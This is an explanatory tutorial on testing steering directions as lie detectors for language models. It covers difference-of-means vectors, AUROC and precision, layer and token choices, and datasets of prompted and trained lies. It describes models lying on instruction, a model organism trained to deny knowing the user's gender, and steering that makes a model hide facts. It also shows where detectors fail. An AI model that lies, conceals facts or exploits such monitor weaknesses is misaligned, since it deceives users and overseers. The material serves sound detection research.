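# Testing a steering direction as a lie detector: thresholds, precision and recall

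## What a steering direction is and what a lie detector must decide

A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to a language model's internal activations to push its behaviour one way, for instance towards honesty or towards deception. They can also project the activations behind an answer onto this vector to get a deception score, with the sign chosen so that a higher score means the answer is more likely to be a lie. If lies score higher than honest answers, the direction works as a lie detector. Scoring an answer takes only one dot product and no further run of the model. As Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies*, this method may also catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text.

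The number may track something that merely accompanies lying in the prompts used to produce the direction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) put eight earlier linear probes (simple classifiers on activations) through three checks for this kind of confusion, and every probe failed at least one. So a direction needs testing before anyone relies on it, and designing that test requires some knowledge of where the direction comes from and what counts as a lie.

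### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vectors passed between layers the "residual stream". Each layer computes an output from a token's vector and adds it back to that vector. The vector at a given token after layer 20 is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the first 20 layers have added.

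The attention part of each layer copies information from one token's vector into another's, so the vector at the last word of an answer can carry information about the question, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the answer so far. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a signal written by an early layer may still be readable many layers later.

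The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. No single entry has to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues observe that if one rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. This is a good reason to look for a *direction* that is associated with lying, which may involve all the entries at once, rather than a single "lying" entry.

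### From contrast prompts to a direction

The usual way to find such a direction starts with contrast prompts: pairs of prompts that differ in honesty and, ideally, in nothing else. A researcher might put the same question to the model twice, once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to lie. The researcher records the residual stream at some layer in both cases, averages the vectors within each group, and subtracts:

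d = (mean activation over deceptive examples) − (mean activation over honest examples)

This is the difference of means, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the same recipe for any concept, using one set of prompts that expresses the concept and another that does not. The recipe yields a candidate vector for every layer and token position, and researchers then have to pick one. Role-play can replace explicit instructions. Al Zami and colleagues had models play deceptive and honest characters answering the same 30 questions, averaged the activations for each character, and subtracted the honest group's mean from the deceptive group's.

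Subtracting one group's mean from the other's removes whatever the two groups share. If both contain the same questions about chemistry and geography, those topics largely cancel out. But any average difference between the groups remains, whether or not it relates to honesty. If the deceptive prompts all contain the word "lie", or all produce shorter answers, the direction will partly reflect that difference too.

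It is also worth remembering that the subtraction always returns a vector. The two groups may sit far apart along it, or they may overlap so much that it is nearly useless for telling them apart. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which the groups overlap considerably along the difference of means although an ordinary linear classifier separates them fairly well. (One remedy adjusts the direction for how widely activations spread within each group.)

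Once the vector exists, there are two things to do with it. Write h for the residual-stream vector at some token. Then:

steering: replace h with h + αd

reading: score = (h · d) / ‖d‖

Steering changes the model's computation, and α sets the strength of the change. Reading measures how far h lies along the direction d, without changing the computation. To score a whole answer, one can average the vectors over its tokens and score the average.

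For example, suppose the honest examples average (1, 2) and the deceptive ones average (4, 6). Then d = (3, 4), which has length 5. The honest mean scores (3 + 8)/5 = 2.2 and the deceptive mean scores (12 + 24)/5 = 7.2. A new answer whose vector is (3, 5) scores (9 + 20)/5 = 5.8, which is closer to the deceptive mean. Deciding whether 5.8 is high enough to call the answer a lie requires a threshold, which d does not provide.

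A direction that steers a model well does not necessarily detect well, so someone who has a vector that makes a model lie on demand still has to test separately whether it detects lies. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a family of directions in three models, ranging from the difference of means to a direction adjusted for within-group spread. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means than the ones that detected best in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

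### Where the idea came from

Early work tried to tell true sentences from false ones. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 short statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", and recorded a model's activations as it processed each one. They trained a small neural network on five topics to predict from those activations whether a statement was true, then tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for another, compared with about 50% for guessing.

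They also tested the classifier on 245 sentences written by one of the models. Its accuracy was only 64% even at the best layer, because it called far too many sentences true. When they raised its cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88, a value they chose using 30% of the sentences, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The classifier had ranked the sentences better than its accuracy at 0.5 suggested, and much of the problem was the choice of cut-off. Later lie detectors have had the same problem.

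The labels in that experiment recorded only whether each sentence was true. Nobody asked the model to mislead anyone, so despite the title, the experiment contained no lies in the ordinary sense.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) introduced the difference of means, which they call a mass-mean probe, in *The Geometry of Truth*. They used plain statements, such as ones placing a city in a country, and added the resulting vector to the activations behind false statements to see whether the model would then label them true. On their scale, 0 means that the intervention had no effect and 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In a 13-billion-parameter model, a difference of means taken from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 on statements about Spanish vocabulary. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier,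 scored 0.33, although the two classified those statements about equally well. This is fairly good evidence that the difference of means had captured something the model uses and not just a correlate. However, at some layers, the line separating true from false city statements was almost at right angles to the line separating the same statements with "not" in them.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced honesty, as distinct from truth, in *Representation Engineering*. They put true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection in prompts that told a chat model to be honest or dishonest. They then extracted the main axis of variation from the differences between paired activations and called it a reading vector. This vector is closely related to the difference of means but is computed differently. Its dot product with the activations distinguished the two instructions in over 90% of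 held-out examples. Adding the vector made the model answer honestly even when the prompt told it to lie, and subtracting it made the model lie about the world's highest mountain, a question it had been answering correctly.

Zou and colleagues then built a simple lie detector that summed the scores over the middle 20 layers. It responded to deliberate falsehoods, but also to hallucinations and to passages in which the model was only considering the consequences of a lie. They found this breadth interesting, and it may well be useful in a general monitor. For a lie detector, however, a response to a hallucination is a false alarm if a lie is defined as a deliberate falsehood.

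### What counts as a lie

A model lies when it states something that it believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses this definition, as does most work on the subject, with variations. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, so it is broader than everyday usage. Lying in this sense also differs from strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. A model could do this without lying, by carefully choosing which truths to tell, and it could also lie without any plan.

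Because the definition depends on belief, the words of an answer may not show whether it is a lie. Al Zami and colleagues give an example from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest answers. When asked whether it knew the answers to various hazardous questions, the model Llama 3.3 70B replied 190 times with exactly the sentence "I do not know the answer." The reply was a lie in the 78 cases where the model had been able to answer the question and honest in the other 112, so a detector that sees only that sentence cannot tell the lies from the honest replies.

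Four situations are easy to run together here, and only two of them are lies.

Sometimes the model only reads a false statement. If a prompt contains the sentence "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", the model may well represent that sentence as false even though it hasn't asserted anything.

Sometimes a model makes an honest mistake, writing something false that it believes. Smith and colleagues mention a model that gets a question wrong because the event happened after its training data ended. A lie detector should not flag such an answer, because there is no hidden knowledge to detect. Most hallucinations are also honest mistakes.

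Lying on instruction is a separate case, in which the prompt tells the model to mislead, or gives it a role that calls for misleading, and the model gives a wrong answer to a question whose right answer it knows. Such lies are easy to produce in bulk, and pairs of honest and deceptive instructions are the standard training material for deception probes. With role-play, however, it can be unclear whether a false answer is a lie. Smith and colleagues told the model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it so hard to talk out of this that they think the prompt had changed its belief. If so, Gemini was not lying when it said it was Qwen.

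Researchers disagree about how to label such cases. Von Klinski and colleagues compare every statement with what the model says as its default assistant self, so they count it as a lie when the model plays a conspiracy theorist and says that the Moon landing was filmed in a studio. They do this because the user receives the same falsehood whatever happens inside the model. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is lying in that context, because that is where a detector has to find its signal. This stricter rule seems better for testing a direction, because the score measures the model's state at the moment of answering. If the persona has displaced the belief, that state may contain no sign of lying, but the looser rule would still count a low score as a failure of the detector.

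Finally, a lie can arise from training, with nothing in the prompt to call for it. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the model used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", but when asked whether it thought the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information. A model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can test detectors on it is called a model organism. Safety researchers worry about a capable model that picks up a hidden aim in training and lies to protect it, and trained lies are closer to this case than instructed ones are. But training a model to say false things does not necessarily make it a liar. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might say it by reflex without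 believing anything about the sky's color, so calling the statement a lie requires independent evidence of what the model believes.

A test on true versus false statements covers only the case in which the model reads. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude deception and compliance with an instruction to answer wrongly from their notion of truth. There is some reason to think the result carries over to lies, since a model that lies about a plain fact writes a sentence that it would presumably represent as false if it read it in a prompt. Later researchers have used truth probes as lie detectors on that basis. There is less reason to think so for "I do not know the answer", which is a claim about the model and not about cities or chemistry. The two kinds of test also score honest mistakes differently. If a detector doesn't flag a sincere error, that counts against it on a test that labels sentences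 by fact, but it is the correct result on a test for lies.

### Four outcomes and five measures

The detector flags an answer as a lie when its score is above a set threshold. Each answer is then a flagged lie, an unflagged lie, a flagged honest answer or an unflagged honest answer. Honest mistakes count as honest answers.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lie | Hit (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
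| Honest answer | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) |

In an invented test of 1,000 answers, 100 are lies. The detector flags 80 of the lies and 45 of the 900 honest answers, which gives 80 hits, 20 misses, 45 false alarms and 855 correct passes.

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of lies that the detector flags:

recall = hits / (hits + misses) = 80/100 = 0.80

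The false positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags:

false positive rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes) = 45/900 = 0.05

Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are lies:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms) = 80/125 = 0.64

People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. In this example the detector wrongly flags only one honest answer in 20, yet more than a third of its flags are wrong, because honest answers far outnumber lies. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from one row of the table, so adding more honest answers of the same kind doesn't change them. Precision is calculated from both rows, so it changes with prevalence, the share of all answers that are lies.

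Balanced accuracy averages the detector's success on the two rows:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2 = (0.80 + 0.95)/2 = 0.875

Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 900 of the 1,000 answers, an accuracy of 0.90. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

All four of these measures depend on the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does without one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest answer:

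AUROC = (pairs in which the lie scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / (number of lies × number of honest answers)

A set of 100 lies and 900 honest answers contains 90,000 pairs of one lie and one honest answer. If there are no ties, an AUROC of 0.9 means that the lie has the higher score in 81,000 of them. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and below 0.5 honest answers tend to score above lies.

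Detectors with the same counts at a threshold can have very different AUROCs, and a detector with a good AUROC can have zero recall. The 80 hits and 45 false alarms above are compatible with any AUROC from 0.76 to 0.99, depending on how the scores are arranged on either side of the threshold. The false denials of knowledge in Liars' Bench are a real example of the second case. The benchmark's own probe, read at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of 0.12 on them, meaning it mostly scored the lies below honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues report that a probe trained the same way but read at the model's middle layer ranked these lies well, yet caught none of them at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. Anyone using that probe as an alarm would care more about the zero recall than the AUROC. The lies generally scored above honest answers to the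 same sort of question, but they all fell below the threshold, which had been set on different material.

In a complete test, contrast prompts give a direction, the direction gives each answer a score, a threshold turns the scores into flags, and comparing the flags with the labels gives the counts. The mass-mean probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) is the simplest version. It subtracts the honest average from the deceptive one, projects each answer onto the difference, and flags answers that score above the threshold.

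## Turning the direction into a deception score

A difference of means is a single vector for a single layer, but an answer produces a residual-stream vector for every token at every layer. A 200-token answer from an 80-layer model leaves 16,000 of them. To get one deception score, a researcher has to decide which layer to read, which tokens to read there, how to combine them, what scale to use and which end of the scale means "lie". The arithmetic after that is short:

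h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

score = w · h̄

Here h₁ to h_T are the vectors of the T chosen tokens at the chosen layer, and w is the direction, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards lies. The usual w is the difference of means, which people have often already computed for steering. A simple correction can make it a better detector but a worse steering vector, so success at steering is a poor guide to detection.

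### Choosing the layer

The detector should read the layer that the direction came from, because a model can represent the same information along different directions at different layers. Middle layers are the usual starting point. Sadeghi and Becker tested ten layers in each of three models, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their best directions separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89 one eighth of the way through the layers and 0.96 to 0.97 halfway through. From three eighths onwards, the AUROC varied by at most 0.04 within any one model, so the choice among those layers made little difference on that task.

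With real lies the layer can matter much more. The Liars' Bench probe, at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers, had an AUROC of 0.12 on false denials of knowledge and 0.93 on the benchmark's insider-trading lies. The layer-40 version that Al Zami and colleagues trained scored 0.94 on the false denials and 0.34 on the insider-trading lies. The averages don't show which layer is better either. When they built the probe at both layers themselves, its mean AUROC over five kinds of lie rose from 0.70 at layer 20 to 0.78 at layer 40, but its recall at the benchmark's threshold fell from 0.49 to 0.28.

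For a fair test, the researcher must pick the layer without using the test data, which rules out trying every layer on that data and reporting the best one. In Qwen2.5-72B, one direction stayed near chance through the first 70% of the layers and then reached 0.85, but the researchers found that layer only by looking at the results, as they acknowledge. Summing the scores over a block of layers, as Zou and colleagues did with the middle 20, makes the result depend less on the choice of any single layer.

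### Choosing the tokens

The default is to average over all the tokens of the answer. Averaging the vectors and then projecting gives the same score as projecting each token and then averaging, because a dot product is linear. Suppose the direction is again (3, 4), with length 5, and the answer has two tokens whose vectors are (2, 4) and (4, 6). The tokens score 4.4 and 7.2, so the answer scores 5.8.

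Taking the maximum instead would give 7.2. That may suit a long reply in which only a few words contain the lie, since an average would dilute their scores. But a maximum tends to grow with the number of tokens, so a long honest answer is more likely to score high than a short one.

Al Zami and colleagues compared several ways of reading the same answers at layer 40 of Llama 3.3 70B. They used a widened version of their role-play direction, which contrasts 12 deceptive characters with 13 honest ones and includes characters who falsely deny knowing things. The recall figures use the benchmark's 1% threshold.

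| Tokens read | Mean AUROC over five kinds of lie | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over the answer | 0.899 | 0.413 |
| Average of the top 10% | 0.908 | 0.531 |
| Maximum | 0.910 | 0.548 |
| First token of the answer | 0.863 | 0.227 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.880 | 0.422 |
| Token just before the answer | 0.825 | 0.383 |

The average and the maximum are about equally good at ranking the lies, but the maximum detects a third more of them at the threshold. At layer 20, the maximum had higher recall despite its lower AUROC (0.858 against 0.887).

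In the bottom row, the score is taken at a token before the model has written anything, so it can only reflect the prompt and whatever the model is preparing to do. A direction that reaches 0.825 there may be responding in good part to the kind of situation in which models lie, which is a concern for anyone who wants to detect lying itself.

Sadeghi and Becker got the opposite result for the maximum. On true and false answers, it lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10 compared with reading only the last token, while averaging lowered it by up to 0.016. They think the maximum did worse because they had computed the direction from last tokens, and such a direction may not suit tokens in the middle of a sentence. When they averaged, they also recomputed the direction from averaged vectors, and the loss was much smaller. The role-play direction came from averages over whole answers, which may be why it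 worked better when every token was scored. The safest rule is to compute the direction from the same kind of tokens that the detector will score.

For models that reason before they answer, the tester must also choose whether to include the reasoning. Al Zami and colleagues tested the widened direction on eight datasets from Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition that they did not enter. Its mean AUROC was 0.705 without the reasoning tokens and 0.799 with them. But reasoning can contain an open admission of the lie, and a detector that depends on such an admission adds little to reading the text.

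One can also ask the model a follow-up question and score its reply. The Liars' Bench version asks whether the last response was deceptive, fills in "No" as the model's reply, and reads the activations at that word. At layer 20, reading the widened role-play direction at the "No" instead of at the answer lowered its AUROC from 0.99 to 0.17 on insider-trading lies and from 0.88 to 0.19 on false denials of knowledge, but only from 0.95 to 0.90 on lies told under instruction. That direction was fitted on ordinary answers, so there is a large mismatch between fitting and scoring. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes how Cooney and colleagues avoid this mismatch. They train their Did-You-Lie probe on conversations that already include the follow-up question, and the probe reads the yes-or-no token of the model's own reply.

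### Fixing the scale and the sign

Scaling w to length 1 or subtracting the same constant from every score doesn't change how the answers rank, so the AUROC stays the same. The scale matters once someone sets a threshold or combines scores. Typical residual-stream vectors in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments had a length of about 10 in the Llama model, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma, so a threshold set for one model can't be reused for another. To add two directions together, Al Zami and colleagues first divided each score by its standard deviation on a set of ordinary answers containing no lies. Dividing each answer's vector by its own length can change the ranking, because the divisor differs from answer to answer.

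When the direction is a difference of means, the order of subtraction determines its sign. Subtracting the honest mean from the deceptive mean makes lies score higher, at least on the contrast prompts. Sadeghi and Becker subtract the false mean from the true mean, so their vector must be negated to serve as a lie score. A principal component, such as the one used for Zou and colleagues' reading vector, has no natural sign, so the researcher must set it using labeled examples.

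The sign has to stay fixed from then on. Flipping it turns an AUROC of 0.12 into 0.88, so a researcher who flips it after seeing the test results can make a badly failing detector look good. Someone using the detector in practice would have no labels and so couldn't tell that the sign needed flipping.

### Correcting for spread within each class

The difference of means does not reflect how much the answers within each group vary. Suppose that lies and honest answers differ by Δμ = (1, 1) on average, and that within each group the two entries are uncorrelated, with variance 9 in the first and 1 in the second. The average difference is the same in both entries, but the first separates lies from honest answers less reliably because it varies more.

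If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same variance, then

AUROC = Φ(gap between the mean scores / √(2 × variance of the scores))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The factor of 2 appears because the AUROC compares two scores, each with its own noise.

Scoring with the plain difference of means, w = (1, 1), gives a gap of 2 and a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√20) = Φ(0.45), or about 0.67. Dividing each entry of Δμ by its variance gives w = (1/9, 1). The gap is then 1/9 + 1 = 1.11, the variance is 9 × (1/9)² + 1 = 1.11, and the AUROC is Φ(0.75), or about 0.77. (Rescaling these vectors to length 1 wouldn't change the AUROC.) The second entry alone would give 0.76, so the plain difference of means does worse than a score that ignores the first entry.

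Real activations also have correlated entries, so the general correction uses the within-class covariance matrix Σ, which records how each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The corrected direction is Σ⁻¹Δμ, known as the Fisher discriminant. When both groups have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no other score gives a higher AUROC.

The difficulty is estimating Σ. It has a row and a column for each of several thousand entries, and researchers usually have fewer examples than that, in which case Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use a family of directions:

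w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to every variance. When λ is very large, it outweighs the real differences in spread, and w becomes the difference of means, the usual steering vector. When λ is small, w corrects strongly for those differences. In the example, λ = 5 gives a direction proportional to (3, 7) and an AUROC of about 0.73, between the two extremes.

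If there are fewer training examples than entries in w, making λ as small as possible can give misleadingly good training results. As λ shrinks, w approaches the part of Δμ along which training examples in the same class don't vary. The training lies then share nearly the same score, and the honest training answers share a different one. This looks like perfect separation, but it may not hold for new answers.

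### Why the best detector is a weaker steering vector

The difference between detecting lies and steering is clearest when the noise is correlated. Suppose lies average 1 higher than honest answers in the first entry and the same in the second, both entries have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The first entry alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. Subtracting 0.9 times the second entry removes most of the shared noise and raises the AUROC to 0.95. But steering with that vector also pushes the second entry, where lies and honest answers don't differ on average, and there is no obvious reason why that would make the model lie.

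Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this happens in practice, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they computed directions from the answers to 408 TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other 409. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. They tried 13 values of λ and the difference of means itself, and used each direction both to score texts and to steer.

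Steering for truthfulness was measured by how much the push raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, the measure was the shift towards positive words at the end of a review. A stronger push usually has a larger effect but also disrupts the model more. To keep a direction from scoring higher just because it disrupted the model more, the researchers compared all directions at the same average change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences.

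Detection worked best at a moderate λ, close to the average within-class variance per entry, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means. Steering worked best at a larger λ, 10 to 316 times that variance, where the direction is much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction that detected best had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

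For sentiment, the moderate-λ direction had only 22% to 54% of the steering effect of the difference of means when detection and steering used the same texts. The first result was less clear because the best detectors steered about as well as the difference of means, but that test used long extracts for detection and short ones for steering.

The 59-of-60 result mentioned earlier came from repeating the comparison at ten layers in each model. In 55 of the 60 combinations, the ranges of near-best directions for the two uses didn't overlap. The one exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of the Llama model, where the difference of means hardly steered the model anyway.

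The layer sweep also shows detection surviving where steering has almost vanished. These are the truthfulness figures for the Llama model, which has 32 layers:

| Layer | AUROC of the best detecting direction | Steering effect of the difference of means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 |

Choosing a layer by its steering effect would lead to layer 10, which also detects well, but would rule out layer 28, which is a good detector even though steering fails there. Sentiment steering was still strong at layer 28, so the layer's late position alone doesn't explain the failure.

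This is good evidence that different vectors work best for the two jobs, but it concerns truth and sentiment rather than deception. The models read answers that the researchers supplied and did not lie themselves. The truthfulness directions also came from the same dataset as their test questions, so an AUROC of 0.96 is weak evidence of how well the correction would work on other material. If the spread within each class is different there, the correction could even make detection worse.

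### Vectors that detect one way and steer the other

A direction that detects a concept can steer the model away from it, which is worse than steering weakly. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found differences of means that reliably detect a concept and reliably suppress it when added. They worked with the outputs of individual attention heads, which copy information between tokens, in three models and for five concepts, including truthfulness and refusal. They steered each head whose vector detected the concept well, at more than 40 strengths. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one vector detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model less wealth-seeking.

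They picked out three such vectors for each pair of model and concept, 45 in all. Because they searched for these cases deliberately, the 45 show that inversion exists across models but not how common it is. Some indirect evidence suggests that it matters in practice. When they used a measure of the effect on later heads to decide which vectors to flip, an established steering method improved in 27 of 30 experiments. These results don't establish whether whole residual-stream directions invert as readily. Still, they show that seeing which way a vector pushes the model is not a reliable way to fix the sign of a deception score.

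In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference of means separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. They also built a second direction from the model's output weights by contrasting words that open a refusal with words that open a compliant answer. This direction controls refusal, but it detected invented things with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

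They also found two directions that both detected invented things almost perfectly, even though the directions were nearly at right angles to each other. Speaking of *the* direction for a concept is therefore misleading, since many vectors can give good scores and some of them may have no effect on the output. But for a simple formatting habit, wrapping code in special marks, one direction both detected the habit and removed it.

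Most of the experiments used one small model and 20 to 55 questions per condition. Invented names may also be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to how the model represents its own knowledge, although its activations separated obscure real names from famous ones nearly as well. Most hallucinations are mistakes rather than lies, so the case is relevant to lie detection only by analogy.

### Steering a model to hide a fact

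Al Zami and colleagues ran a steering test much closer to lying. They gave 27 role-play scenarios to Llama 3.3 70B, each with an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it, and measured how often the model disclosed the fact. Without steering, the disclosure score was 0.48, counting partial disclosures as half. Adding the widened role-play direction at layer 40 lowered the score to 0.20, a drop of 0.28 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.41). Two random directions of the same size gave scores of 0.48 and 0.52.

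The test was small, with one answer per scenario and one strength in each direction. A single AI assistant judged every answer without knowing which direction had produced it. An earlier run that scaled the push differently showed no effect beyond that of random directions. The steered answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the vector may have worked by changing the model's speaking style.

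What makes the test useful is that the same vectors also have detection scores on real lies:

| Direction | Disclosure when added | Mean AUROC, five kinds of lie | AUROC, false denials of knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widened role-play | 0.20 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| Original role-play | 0.20 | 0.798 | 0.593 |
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.39 | 0.778 | 0.936 |

The two role-play directions had the same effect on disclosure, but the widened one ranks false denials well while the other is not far above chance. Much of the widened direction's advantage comes from the wording of the denials. The trained probe has the highest AUROC of the three on these denials, even though it had no clear steering effect (its interval includes zero). Comparing steering effects would not have shown these differences in detection.

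A still smaller experiment by Al Zami and colleagues again complicates the sign. They built another direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, with the same denial written in after each. A high score means that the model knows the answer it is denying, and so is lying. Pushing the model towards the low end raised its denials of answers it could still give from 5% to 70%. Pushing it away from what the detector scores as lying therefore produced more false denials. One reading is that the push weakened the model's sense of knowing, in which case it may have believed its denials. Al Zami and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

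### How much a steering result should count

If steering with a vector makes a model conceal things and steering with random vectors of the same size doesn't, then later layers respond to the vector in a way that matters for concealment, and the vector probably doesn't just reflect the wording of the contrast prompts. A high AUROC on similar prompts can't establish this.

Some evidence also suggests that good steering vectors will be decent detectors on average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared 36 behaviours in one Llama model and found that steering was more reliable where the two groups were better separated along the vector. But the same thesis found that vectors from different styles of prompt pointed in distinct directions and steered about equally well. Those vectors would give the same answer different scores, and comparing how well they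 steer wouldn't show which score to trust.

A steering vector that works is a reasonable candidate for a lie detector, though one that fails to steer may still detect lies. The sensible next step is to compute the corrected direction from the same contrast prompts and compare it with the plain difference of means by scoring both on answers already known to be honest or dishonest.

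## Collecting known lies and truthful answers

To test a detector, researchers need answers labeled independently of it. Whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believed, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers usually infer the belief from what the same model says when it has no reason to lie. If they infer wrongly and label an honest answer a lie, a detector that correctly classifies the answer as honest is counted as having missed a lie.

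### Lies about trivia

Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a set of prompted lies called Varied Deception. They started from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions, and used the model Claude 4.6 Opus to remove questions whose listed answer was wrong or wasn't the only right one. Each remaining question then goes to the subject model under three kinds of system prompt:

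1. A neutral prompt. If the model answers correctly, the researchers take this as evidence that it believes the answer. Otherwise they drop the question.
2. A randomly chosen prompt that encourages honesty. This gives the honest sample.
3. A randomly chosen prompt that encourages lying. This gives the lie.

Suppose the question is which planet has the Great Red Spot. If a model answers "Jupiter" under the neutral prompt and "Saturn" under the lying prompt, the second answer is apparently a lie, because the model gave the correct answer under the neutral prompt. If another model answers "Saturn" under the neutral prompt, the question is excluded for that model, because "Saturn" under the lying prompt might be a mistake rather than a lie. The final set of questions is therefore different for each model.

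The evaluation set has about 5,000 samples, roughly 40 for each of 64 honesty prompts and 64 lying prompts. The lying prompts give the model different motives to lie, including direct instructions, pressure and role-play. With only one lying prompt, a detector could do well just by recognising its wording. Half of the lying prompts also tell the model to keep up the lie when challenged, which makes the lies harder to catch for detectors that rely on follow-up questions. Cooney and colleagues made another 3,000 samples for tuning, with separate questions and 10 separate prompts of each kind.

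Open-ended trivia suits the neutral check because a model is unlikely to guess the right answer. Multiple-choice questions are riskier. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it gets 70% right, and one in seven of the questions that pass the check is a lucky guess. Asking each question twice, with the options reordered, would cut that share to one in 25 if the guesses were independent.

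A researcher using this method should also compare each answer given under a lying prompt with the correct one, since models don't always follow instructions to lie. Truthful answers to these prompts shouldn't be counted as lies.

The neutral check also removes most honest mistakes, because it drops the questions that the model gets wrong. The resulting set is good for comparing lies with correct answers but is of little use for testing whether a detector flags honest mistakes as lies. To test that, one could keep some of the dropped questions and label the model's wrong answer to each as honest if the model gives the same answer under an honesty prompt.

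Some researchers instead write the lies themselves and have the model process them as if they were its own replies. This gives them exact control over the wording, but a detector fitted to lies the model didn't produce may learn features that are absent when a model lies on its own. In 2026, Anthropic addressed this concern by collecting lies that open-weight models had produced themselves in 12 settings.

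Trivia also covers only a narrow range of lies. It leaves out lies about the model's own plans, which can't be checked against a list of correct answers. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, on the Aletheia's Quest competition, identifies the same limit in the contest's prompted and trained lies, many of which concerned factual claims that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals or intent.

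### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers often assume too much about what a model believes or intends when they assign labels like these. They focus mainly on strategic deception, but their objections also apply to sets of ordinary lies.

Smith and colleagues describe a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. It probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. They compare such behaviour to an opossum playing dead, which is deceptive but instinctive, unlike a poker player's bluff, which depends on what the opponent will think. To tell reflex from strategy, a researcher can change what the audience believes and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, the prompt could say that Alice already has the right answer. A model that was deceiving her strategically would then have a reason to change its approach,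 but one acting on reflex would probably keep giving wrong answers.

A wrong answer given by reflex is still a lie if the model knows it is wrong. But the training may instead have taught the model that the right answer changes when Alice asks, in which case the model would not be lying.

Role-play also makes it hard to decide which false answers count as lies. In one scenario from MASK, a public test of honesty in language models, the system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a security incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that it was, and also described its own stiff posture and steady voice. MASK's procedure would label this reply dishonest, but it reads like fiction, and the model may have been playing a character rather than trying to deceive the user.

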